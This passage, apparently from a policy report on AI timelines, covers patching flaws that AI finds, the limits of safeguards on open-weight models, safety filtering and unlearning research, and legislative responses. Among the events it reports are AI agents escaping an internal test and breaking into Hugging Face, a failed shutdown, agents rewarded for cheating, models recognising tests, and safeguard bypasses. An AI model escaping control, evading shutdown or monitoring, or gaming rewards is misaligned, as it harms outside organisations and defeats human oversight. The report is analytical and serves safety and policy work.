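From then on, the head start depended on the blocks in Fable 5. Attackers still had to wait for an open-weight model unless someone got around the blocks, in which case the head start had ended after nine weeks, when maintainers had patched very little. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests and never worked on Anthropic's protected models. This result is encouraging, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and a skilled attacker would try more than simple techniques.

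The June release did little for defenders outside the programme, because the blocks applied to them too. On 21 August Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in a code-scanning product, which gives business customers a list of flaws and suggested patches but no direct access to the model. It also announced a fund with $35 million in credits for open-source security. In October, when GLM-5.3 was already public, Anthropic opened a tiered programme that security teams can apply to join.

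### The timing condition with these figures

Anthropic knew of the danger and had decided what to do by 7 April, so D and A are close to zero if the clock starts that day. The calculation also needs these assumptions:

- Attackers get the ability when an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, and not sooner through theft, a bypassed safeguard or a secret model of their own.
- The lags measured on other models apply to Mythos Preview.
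- Maintainers patch a flaw two weeks after the report (B), and users install the patch within 45 days (S). Finders usually wait about 45 days after a patch before they publish the details.
- The harm becomes irreversible as soon as attackers have the model. This is stricter than reality, since they also need time to use it.

For one flaw, B and S then total 59 days. The last column shows the latest date maintainers could receive the report and still finish in time.

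| Basis for H | H, from 7 April | Window closes | Latest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, shortest lag | 4 months | 7 August 2026 | 9 June |
| GLM-5.3, if it counts as a match | Just under 5 months | About 28 August 2026 | About 30 June |
| Epoch AI, shortest lag | 6 months | 7 October 2026 | 9 August |
| AISI and Epoch AI, longest lag | 7 months | 7 November 2026 | 9 September |
| AISI's lag plus 7 months | 11 to 14 months | March to June 2027 | January to April 2027 |

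The last row accounts for Mythos Preview being seven months ahead of the trend. Open-weight models would have needed seven more months to catch up if they had kept to the old trend, but GLM-5.3's result on the Chrome flaws suggests they were faster.

A single flaw easily passes the test in every row, and Mozilla repaired hundreds in time, but the open-source flaws as a group fail it. All 1,596 reports sent by 22 May met even the earliest deadline, but by early September maintainers had patched only 421 flaws. By 2 November, five days before the seven-month window closed, they had patched 629 of 5,087. At the current pace, even the 14 months in the last row would be too short. B is two weeks only if a maintainer can start at once, and most of these flaws are waiting in a queue.

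Late repairs still help because each one closes a flaw to attackers who have not yet used it. But a model that was better at finding flaws would add to the queue of those waiting to be checked and patched, unless it also took over that work. Z.ai has already published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux, and many of the same maintainers will have to deal with those too.

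## AI models already published: what can still be changed

Project Glasswing had to race against open-weight models because nobody can recall one after it is published. Most of the work of making such a model safe must therefore be done before publication. The protections researchers have tested so far make misuse harder but don't prevent it.

### What a developer publishes

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Developers set them through training and store them in files. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, according to its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*. At one byte each, they take up about 750 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

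Many safeguards operate outside a model's weights. A company that hosts a model can screen requests and answers, look for suspicious accounts and ban users. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does change the weights, but people who have them can often undo that training easily.

Anthropic was able to suspend and change Claude Fable 5 after release because it hosted the model. It released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards to make it identify software flaws. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests,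 which blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier in place for every user, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often. By Anthropic's account, several weaker models could find the same flaws, so the suspension may have prevented little harm.

Z.ai cannot recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. The model's Hugging Face page has shown 410,074 downloads in a month, though one user may account for several, and other people have already published 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. If Z.ai discovered a serious fault, it could release a corrected model and Hugging Face could delete the old page, but every existing copy would still work.

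Old copies of ordinary software also stay in use, but their users have a reason to update. A server without the patch against the Slammer worm put its owner at risk. A model that helps people break into computers mainly endangers others, and an attacker has no reason to install a version that refuses. Add-on safeguards have the same limit. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images against written rules, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Shieldstral can help a business keep its own chatbot within those rules, but an attacker can leave it out.

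### What the tests of GLM-5.2 found

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

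GLM-5.2 was close to the best closed models at answering science questions but much further behind at hacking. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 91 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93 per cent. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent.

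GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI wrote, even when the testers added publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building exploits with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. SaferAI, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test. The two sets of results are compatible if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to how a request is worded. CAISI treats its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it left the built-in refusals in place and an attacker could remove them.

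CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai had published the weights. The findings could warn defenders and influence the next model, but they came too late to change GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release the model's weights. Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Moonshot had very little time to act on these findings, but it could still have changed its plans.

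### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights two weeks later. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it worked on the safeguards. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) confirmed that the weights came out roughly on schedule. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction on access with OpenAI and Anthropic's policy of requiring organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models.

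The delay gave defenders a short head start. At the pace of repair under Project Glasswing, open-source maintainers could patch about 50 flaws in two weeks. The safeguards added little lasting protection, because simple techniques defeated them in most of Anthropic's later tests.

GLM-5.3 also shows why a test at release can underestimate what a published model could later do. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of its gains to further training. By Z.ai's figures, that training raised the ExploitBench score from 24 to 54 per cent in two months. Other groups with enough skill and computing power could probably improve a downloaded model in a similar way. A developer that judges a model safe to publish is therefore also guessing what others will be able to turn it into.

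### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The filtering had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a list of worrying words. It passed documents with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90 per cent of the total.
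2. A small AI classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list caught. The two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers then tested what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gave the correct one 46 per cent of the time, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which a model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the choices. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, with no apparent loss of general knowledge.

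The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power, but nobody has measured how much this would hinder an attacker.

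Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. GLM-5.3 has about a hundred times as many parameters as the models in the study, and a much larger model might infer some of the missing facts. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as helping with harmful requests.

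Hacking would be especially hard to filter out, because it draws on the programming skill that makes a coding model useful. Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than expected as the company trained the model more. This was only partly accidental, since Axios reported that Z.ai had also let the model practise finding flaws. A developer can leave out that practice much more easily than it can remove computer code from the training data.

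Filtering training data is also of little use as a late fix. A developer that discovers a danger in a finished model has to train a new one from the beginning, and any published copies of the old model keep what they learned.

### Unlearning and resistance to tampering

Unlearning would suit a late discovery better, because developers apply it to a finished model. It trains the model to lose a particular kind of knowledge and keep the rest. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest unlearning methods, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. They applied circuit breaking to their unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model. It hid the knowledge slightly better than filtering did on multiple-choice questions. But its protection was far less durable, and could even wear off by accident when someone adapted the model to a harmless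 purpose.

A likely reason is that training a finished model often changes its behaviour only superficially and leaves its old abilities in place. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) finds that unlearned models are vulnerable to retraining and proposes a more resistant method. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes another, but warns developers not to treat unlearning as a complete guarantee, since its tests did not cover every way of recovering the knowledge.

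A more durable approach may be to train a new model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, so that no hidden traces of it remain to be recovered. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Lee and colleagues had some success with this in 2025, but only with models of up to 500 million parameters and up to 500 steps of retraining.

Some developers try to make safeguards that resist tampering. One technique, latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal workings to provoke unwanted behaviour, then trains the model not to produce it. O'Brien and colleagues added this and circuit breaking to their filtered models and tested them against several kinds of tampering. The combination gave the best protection overall. It resisted some attacks better than filtering alone did, and it made the models worse at using dangerous information supplied by a user. But no version withstood an attack that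 combined two methods.

| Protection | When the developer applies it | How durable it proved |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Before training | Up to 10,000 steps of retraining |
| Unlearning by circuit breaking | After training | Much less; it sometimes failed by accident |
| Filtering plus tamper resistance | Before and after training | Best overall, but failed against a combined attack |

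All three rows come from one study of small models with one kind of knowledge, so the ranking is more reliable than the figures. The ranking counts against relying on late fixes, because the most durable single protection was the one developers have to apply first.

### The case for openness

Hugging Face needed an open-weight model during the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its security team first tried to use leading hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. This also kept stolen passwords and attack data from leaving the company, according to Hugging Face's *Security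 incident disclosure* (2026).

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded from this that AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively", with access for every defender (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). He is not neutral, because the company's business depends on open models, but the episode is good evidence that hosted safeguards can obstruct defenders in an emergency. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. He argues in The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

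The example is also a better argument for releasing GLM-5.2 than for releasing GLM-5.3. Hugging Face needed a model that could read attack logs, and GLM-5.2 did this well even though it was far behind the best models at building exploits. A developer could publish models at that level and withhold stronger ones or give them only to approved defenders. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

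Publishing a model's weights also helps research. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without using Z.ai's service, and AISI says that some of its safety research needs access to weights. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study how filtering changes a model's inner workings. Approved researchers could do some of this work with private access, but the developer would then choose who could examine its product.

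Open models also leave less power with a few companies and the governments that can give them orders. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an analysis in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that governments will increasingly want open models for this reason. The suspension of Fable 5 is an example of what they fear. One order in Washington led to customers everywhere losing the model on the same day. Nobody could have cut off a company running GLM-5.2 on its own servers in that way.

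Interconnects argues that a national ban on strong open models could not work, because another country would train one and release it. This is a serious objection to relying on one country's ban, but if the ban delayed the release, defenders would still have more time to repair their software.

### What remains after release

Once dangerous weights are public, protection has to come from outside the model. Defenders can make targets harder to attack, whichever model an attacker uses. Hugging Face fixed the flaws that let the agents in, replaced the exposed credentials and changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, any day of the week. A small hospital or a volunteer software project may not have the staff to do the same.

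Limits on materials can help against biological and chemical weapons, but not against hacking, which requires no such materials. A model may explain how to make a pathogen, but the user still needs equipment, laboratory skill and often synthetic DNA. DNA suppliers can check both the order and the customer. Controls on uranium have similarly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, even though the basic physics is public.

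Even compressed versions of GLM-5.3 need substantial hardware, so many users will rent it, and a cloud company can cut off a customer it catches attacking others. IlSoftware.it reports that the licence requires some large hosting companies to pass a security review by Z.ai, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes it as an MIT licence, a standard form with no such condition. Neither measure affects someone who runs the model on their own machines. Cost is also a weak barrier, since AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46.

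Police and courts can punish attackers and deter some others, as when a US court convicted Robert Morris in 1990 for releasing his worm. But they first have to identify the attackers. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own investigation provided the answer, but a criminal group would not have come forward. In August the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. Prosecution is especially difficult when the attackers live in a country that will not extradite them.

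The table compares Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 with Z.ai's attempt to make GLM-5.3 safer before publishing it.

| Quantity | Fable 5, hosted | GLM-5.3, open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| D, noticing | At most 3 days after release | None; Z.ai knew before publication |
| A, agreeing | Less than a day to suspend the model | Short; Z.ai had decided by 14 August |
| B, building | Under 3 weeks for the new classifier | About 2 weeks of work on safeguards |
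| S, spreading | Immediate when access returned on 1 July | Immediate for safeguards added before release; never complete for later ones |
| H, time available | Unknown; the reported bypass probably did little harm | About 2 weeks, from the announcement to publication |

Z.ai noticed the danger earlier than Anthropic noticed the bypass, and it could act without anyone else's consent. But because of the release, it had only two weeks to make any repair that had to reach every copy. Z.ai had chosen that deadline and could have extended it at any time before publication.

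## Laws and proposals for slowing AI after the 2026 incidents

Z.ai chose when to publish GLM-5.3 and OpenAI chose when to restart its training, but a law can take such decisions away from companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, legislators, prosecutors and many of the industry's employees asked for rules or tools that would do this. By 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, none of Congress, California or the European Union had adopted a new safety rule in response. The existing rules fitted the case badly because their drafters had mostly been thinking of models on sale to the public, while the agents had escaped from an internal test.

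| Measure | Status on 6 December 2026 | Reach over an internal test like July's |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | None in July's case, according to state officials |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August | Disputed |
| New York's frontier AI law | Passed; takes effect in 2027 | Untested |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed; audits start in 2028 | Untested |
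| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Doubtful |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee | Probable |
| White House accord and Paris Call | Signed, voluntary | Up to the companies |
| UN framework | A goal for November 2027 | None yet |

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Yet OpenAI did not have to report the July breach. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the governor's emergency office said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 covers a short list of incidents, such as injuries, deaths and dangerous deception by a model, and only when they happen outside an evaluation.

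An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch to shut a model down at once. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after eight members of Congress had called the dangers behind it hypothetical. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the breach. Nobody can test that now, but auditors would have had a chance to examine OpenAI's practices before the accident. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, and the company also opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

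On 9 September Newsom signed two laws that set up a framework for independent AI audits and a state register of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Legislators had introduced both in 2025, so they were not a response to the breach. On 18 September Newsom told state agencies to draft proposals by 16 November on a kill switch, outside evaluators and wider incident reporting (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

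California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He is suing under public nuisance and unfair competition law, both much older than AI. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

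### The European Union

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. Developers must be open about these models and reduce their risks, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the incidents in which their agents had attacked other organisations. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

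Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's case is stronger because the harm fell on outside organisations that had not agreed to take part in any experiment. An investigation could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

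### State laws to come and two bills in Congress

New York's law resembles California's and takes effect in 2027. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring outside auditors to check, starting in 2028, that developers follow their own safety plans, according to Mother Jones.

Two bills in the House of Representatives would let the federal government stop a model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced one of them, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July. It would apply to a company that offers others an AI system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The company would have to keep the ability to stop the system, cut off individual users and shut the system down completely, and would have to report incidents within 15 days.

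After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or pay up to $20 million a day. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involves a loss of control, interference with a shutdown, hiding from monitoring, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage.

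Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover an incident like the July breach, because the breach began inside such a test and one of the models was unreleased. A government lawyer could reply that the agents left the structured test when they got onto the internet, but officials should not have to win that argument during an emergency. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI told the public what had happened, which helps explain the gap and supports Mustafa Suleyman's point that regulators write rules for what they can anticipate.

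Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the broader FRONTIER Act. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out duties that increase with company size, and each tier adds to the duties of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
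| Large | Revenue above $50 million and $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Retain a licensed verifier, who can see records at any time |

A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. This power suits an escape like July's much better than the Kill Switch Act does, because it covers internal use. But a catastrophic risk means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Secretary could have stopped OpenAI's test only by showing that something far worse than the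 actual break-in was about to happen.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new requirements for audits, transparency and incident reports. Its sponsors aimed that clause at the laws of California, New York and Illinois, so passing the bill could remove some of the few rules already in place. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, but a week later she had not published revised text.

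Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January, and Lieu wants his passed by then. In the Senate, John Kennedy has proposed a kill switch for AI, and Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators said not to expect quick progress.

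The November elections improved the prospects for a law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone takes part, so Democrats will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. They also disagree about what the law should contain, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

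### Voluntary promises

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no legal duties (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration also has an unpublished framework for testing advanced models. It describes the tests as voluntary, but critics told *Mother Jones* that they amount to licensing by unclear standards.

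Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That would be very fast. The Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole, even though diplomats had started negotiating before the discovery.

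### Preparing to slow down

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work. It does not ask anyone to slow down now, or specify what the tools are or who would decide when to use them.

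The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it. By one rough count based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of human extinction from AI, thinks the statement's wording is far too mild. He argues that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. He also doubts that security measures or oversight could hold back a superintelligent system that improves itself. Mowshowitz agrees that the statement understates the danger but defends its vagueness, because people could sign it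 without agreeing on how large the risk is or whether it is time to slow down. The vagueness helped the statement gain signatures but left the hard decisions open.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a laboratory show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). If a model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

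perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives the right word a probability of 1/8 every time has a perplexity of 8, and a better one that gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Laboratories could agree on a text, measure every model on it and set a minimum perplexity that nobody may go below without approval.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. GLM-5.3 supports his argument. Z.ai attributes all of the model's gains to further training of an unchanged base model, so a limit on the base model's perplexity would not have caught them.

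Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A laboratory could stay within the limit by getting a worse score, which is much easier than getting a good one. His remaining objection, perhaps the most serious, is that laboratories at the limit would turn to more reinforcement learning. This kind of training can reward a model for cheating, as it did with some of OpenAI's agents. The limit might then slow the safer part of development and speed up the riskier part.

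### Why a company hesitates to stop alone

A simple game shows the competitive problem. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue. Each outcome has two invented numbers, its value to A and then its value to B, counting profits and the chance of disaster.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by both pausing.

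A fine of more than 1 for continuing makes pausing the better choice in both columns. If inspectors catch only half the violations, the fine has to be more than 2. An agreement therefore needs either good inspection or very heavy penalties.

The companies may fear disaster more than these numbers assume. Suppose each values racing ahead alone at 2 instead of 4. Each company then prefers to pause if the other pauses, and to continue if the other continues. Reliable evidence that the other has paused is then enough, without a fine. This version fits the employees' statement fairly well, since the employees blame pressure not to slow down alone and ask for tools to slow down together. An agreement to pause might still need government approval, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

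Anthropic's change of policy shows how strong the pressure is. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, and Kaplan told Time that commitments by one company made little sense while its competitors moved ahead quickly. Anthropic had built much of its reputation on caution, so a voluntary pledge by a less cautious company probably deserves even less trust. OpenAI's two-week pause that summer shows that a company can stop briefly after an accident, but a six-month pause would be a much harder test.

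### Objections to a government brake

The heaviest duties in the two federal bills fall only on companies with very large revenues, so the bills largely avoid keeping out small companies, which critics suspect is why large ones want regulation. The choice of auditor is a bigger worry. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the July breach, OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded, according to Mission Local. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act could see far more, but the developer would still hire it. Congress ended a similar arrangement for steamboats in 1852 by putting the inspectors on government salaries, and it could do the same for AI.

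The objection that carries the most weight in the White House is that Chinese companies may take the lead if American ones slow down alone. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind on hacking. American companies would keep some of that lead if they paused for two months, but none if they paused for a year. Mother Jones adds that winning the race is worth little if the winner cannot control its own system. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. Each country would still have to check that the other was complying, which is harder with chips than with uranium.

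Ball has also questioned whether the government knows enough to use a brake. In June, before he joined OpenAI, he wrote that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had any experience of frontier AI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong forum post, makes a related complaint about the bill. In an example of what can go wrong, the June order against Claude Fable 5 cut off every customer when the government had meant to exclude only foreign nationals. Licensed verifiers would bring in some expertise, and the government's own testing body, CAISI, has produced careful assessments of Chinese models. But someone in the Commerce Department would still have to decide within days whether to believe a verifier's warning.

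A shutdown order is also useless if the shutdown fails. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Mother Jones that he knew of no public evidence of any AI company holding the equivalent of a fire drill. The failed automatic shutdown during OpenAI's second escape supports his concern. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a shutdown capability but not to rehearse using it, a requirement Congress could add in one sentence.

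Casper also thinks that within months a model may be able to steal its own weights, break into other computers and run copies of itself there. Switching off the developer's own servers would not stop those copies. Frontier models need a lot of hardware, so cloud companies might notice some of the copies, but both bills direct their shutdown orders at developers. A kill switch is therefore useful mainly before a model escapes, so its success depends mostly on someone noticing the danger early. When asked what policy could deal with copies that had already escaped, Casper said he didn't really know.

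### The wait for a binding response

| Quantity | New law after the July breach |
|---|---|
| D, noticing | About 10 days, from the intrusion to OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July |
| A, agreeing | Unfinished after 138 days |
| B, building | 90 days for the first rules under the Kill Switch Act and 180 for the main ones under the FRONTIER Act, once either passes |
| S, spreading | Probably short, since few companies meet the thresholds |
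| H, time available | Unknown |

The first binding response was arguably the subpoena Bonta served on OpenAI in September, six to ten weeks after the disclosure. It required the company to provide information but did not restrict its tests, and in November his office said that OpenAI had still not answered its detailed questions. He filed a lawsuit 118 days after the disclosure, but it will bind nobody until a court rules. If the Kill Switch Act became law on 3 January 2027, its first rules would be due on 3 April, more than eight months after the disclosure, and they might not apply to a test like the one in July 2026.

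## Whether AI safety research can be ready in time

A law or a pause can hold back a dangerous AI system, but making the system safe takes research, and developers need the results before the danger arrives or very soon after. Research done early shortens B, the time needed to build a fix, much as chemists' existing knowledge of substitutes sped up the phase-out of CFCs. By late 2026, safety researchers could usually make a new model behave better than the last one, but they could not show that their methods would still work on a model more capable than the people checking it.

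### What "ready" would mean

Safety research would be ready for the next generation of AI if developers had training methods that make a model's aims reliable, tests that reveal when those methods have failed, and evidence that both will keep working as models become more capable.

*An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes the two main ways developers now shape a model's aims. In one, another AI system usually grades the model's actions against written principles, and training rewards the actions that fit. This works well on average but can fail in situations the training did not cover. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents still refrained from manipulating people but took other actions that went against what they had been taught in other situations. The other builds on what the model learned from human writing, for example by adding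 documents that encourage good behaviour. Pachocki warns that later training on very hard goals can undo this. The model may keep producing well-meaning thoughts but distort them to justify whatever reaches the goal.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, considers automated auditing the best way so far to test AI models. He describes the method in *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026. One AI system receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a threatened shutdown, and tries to provoke the target model into misbehaving. Another AI system then judges the transcript. The judge can be wrong, and the target may recognise the test. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. After Anthropic removed that data, the model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less. Leike therefore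 thinks that test recognition explains little of the improvement in Anthropic's models. Test recognition remains a problem, as Astra's test results showed.

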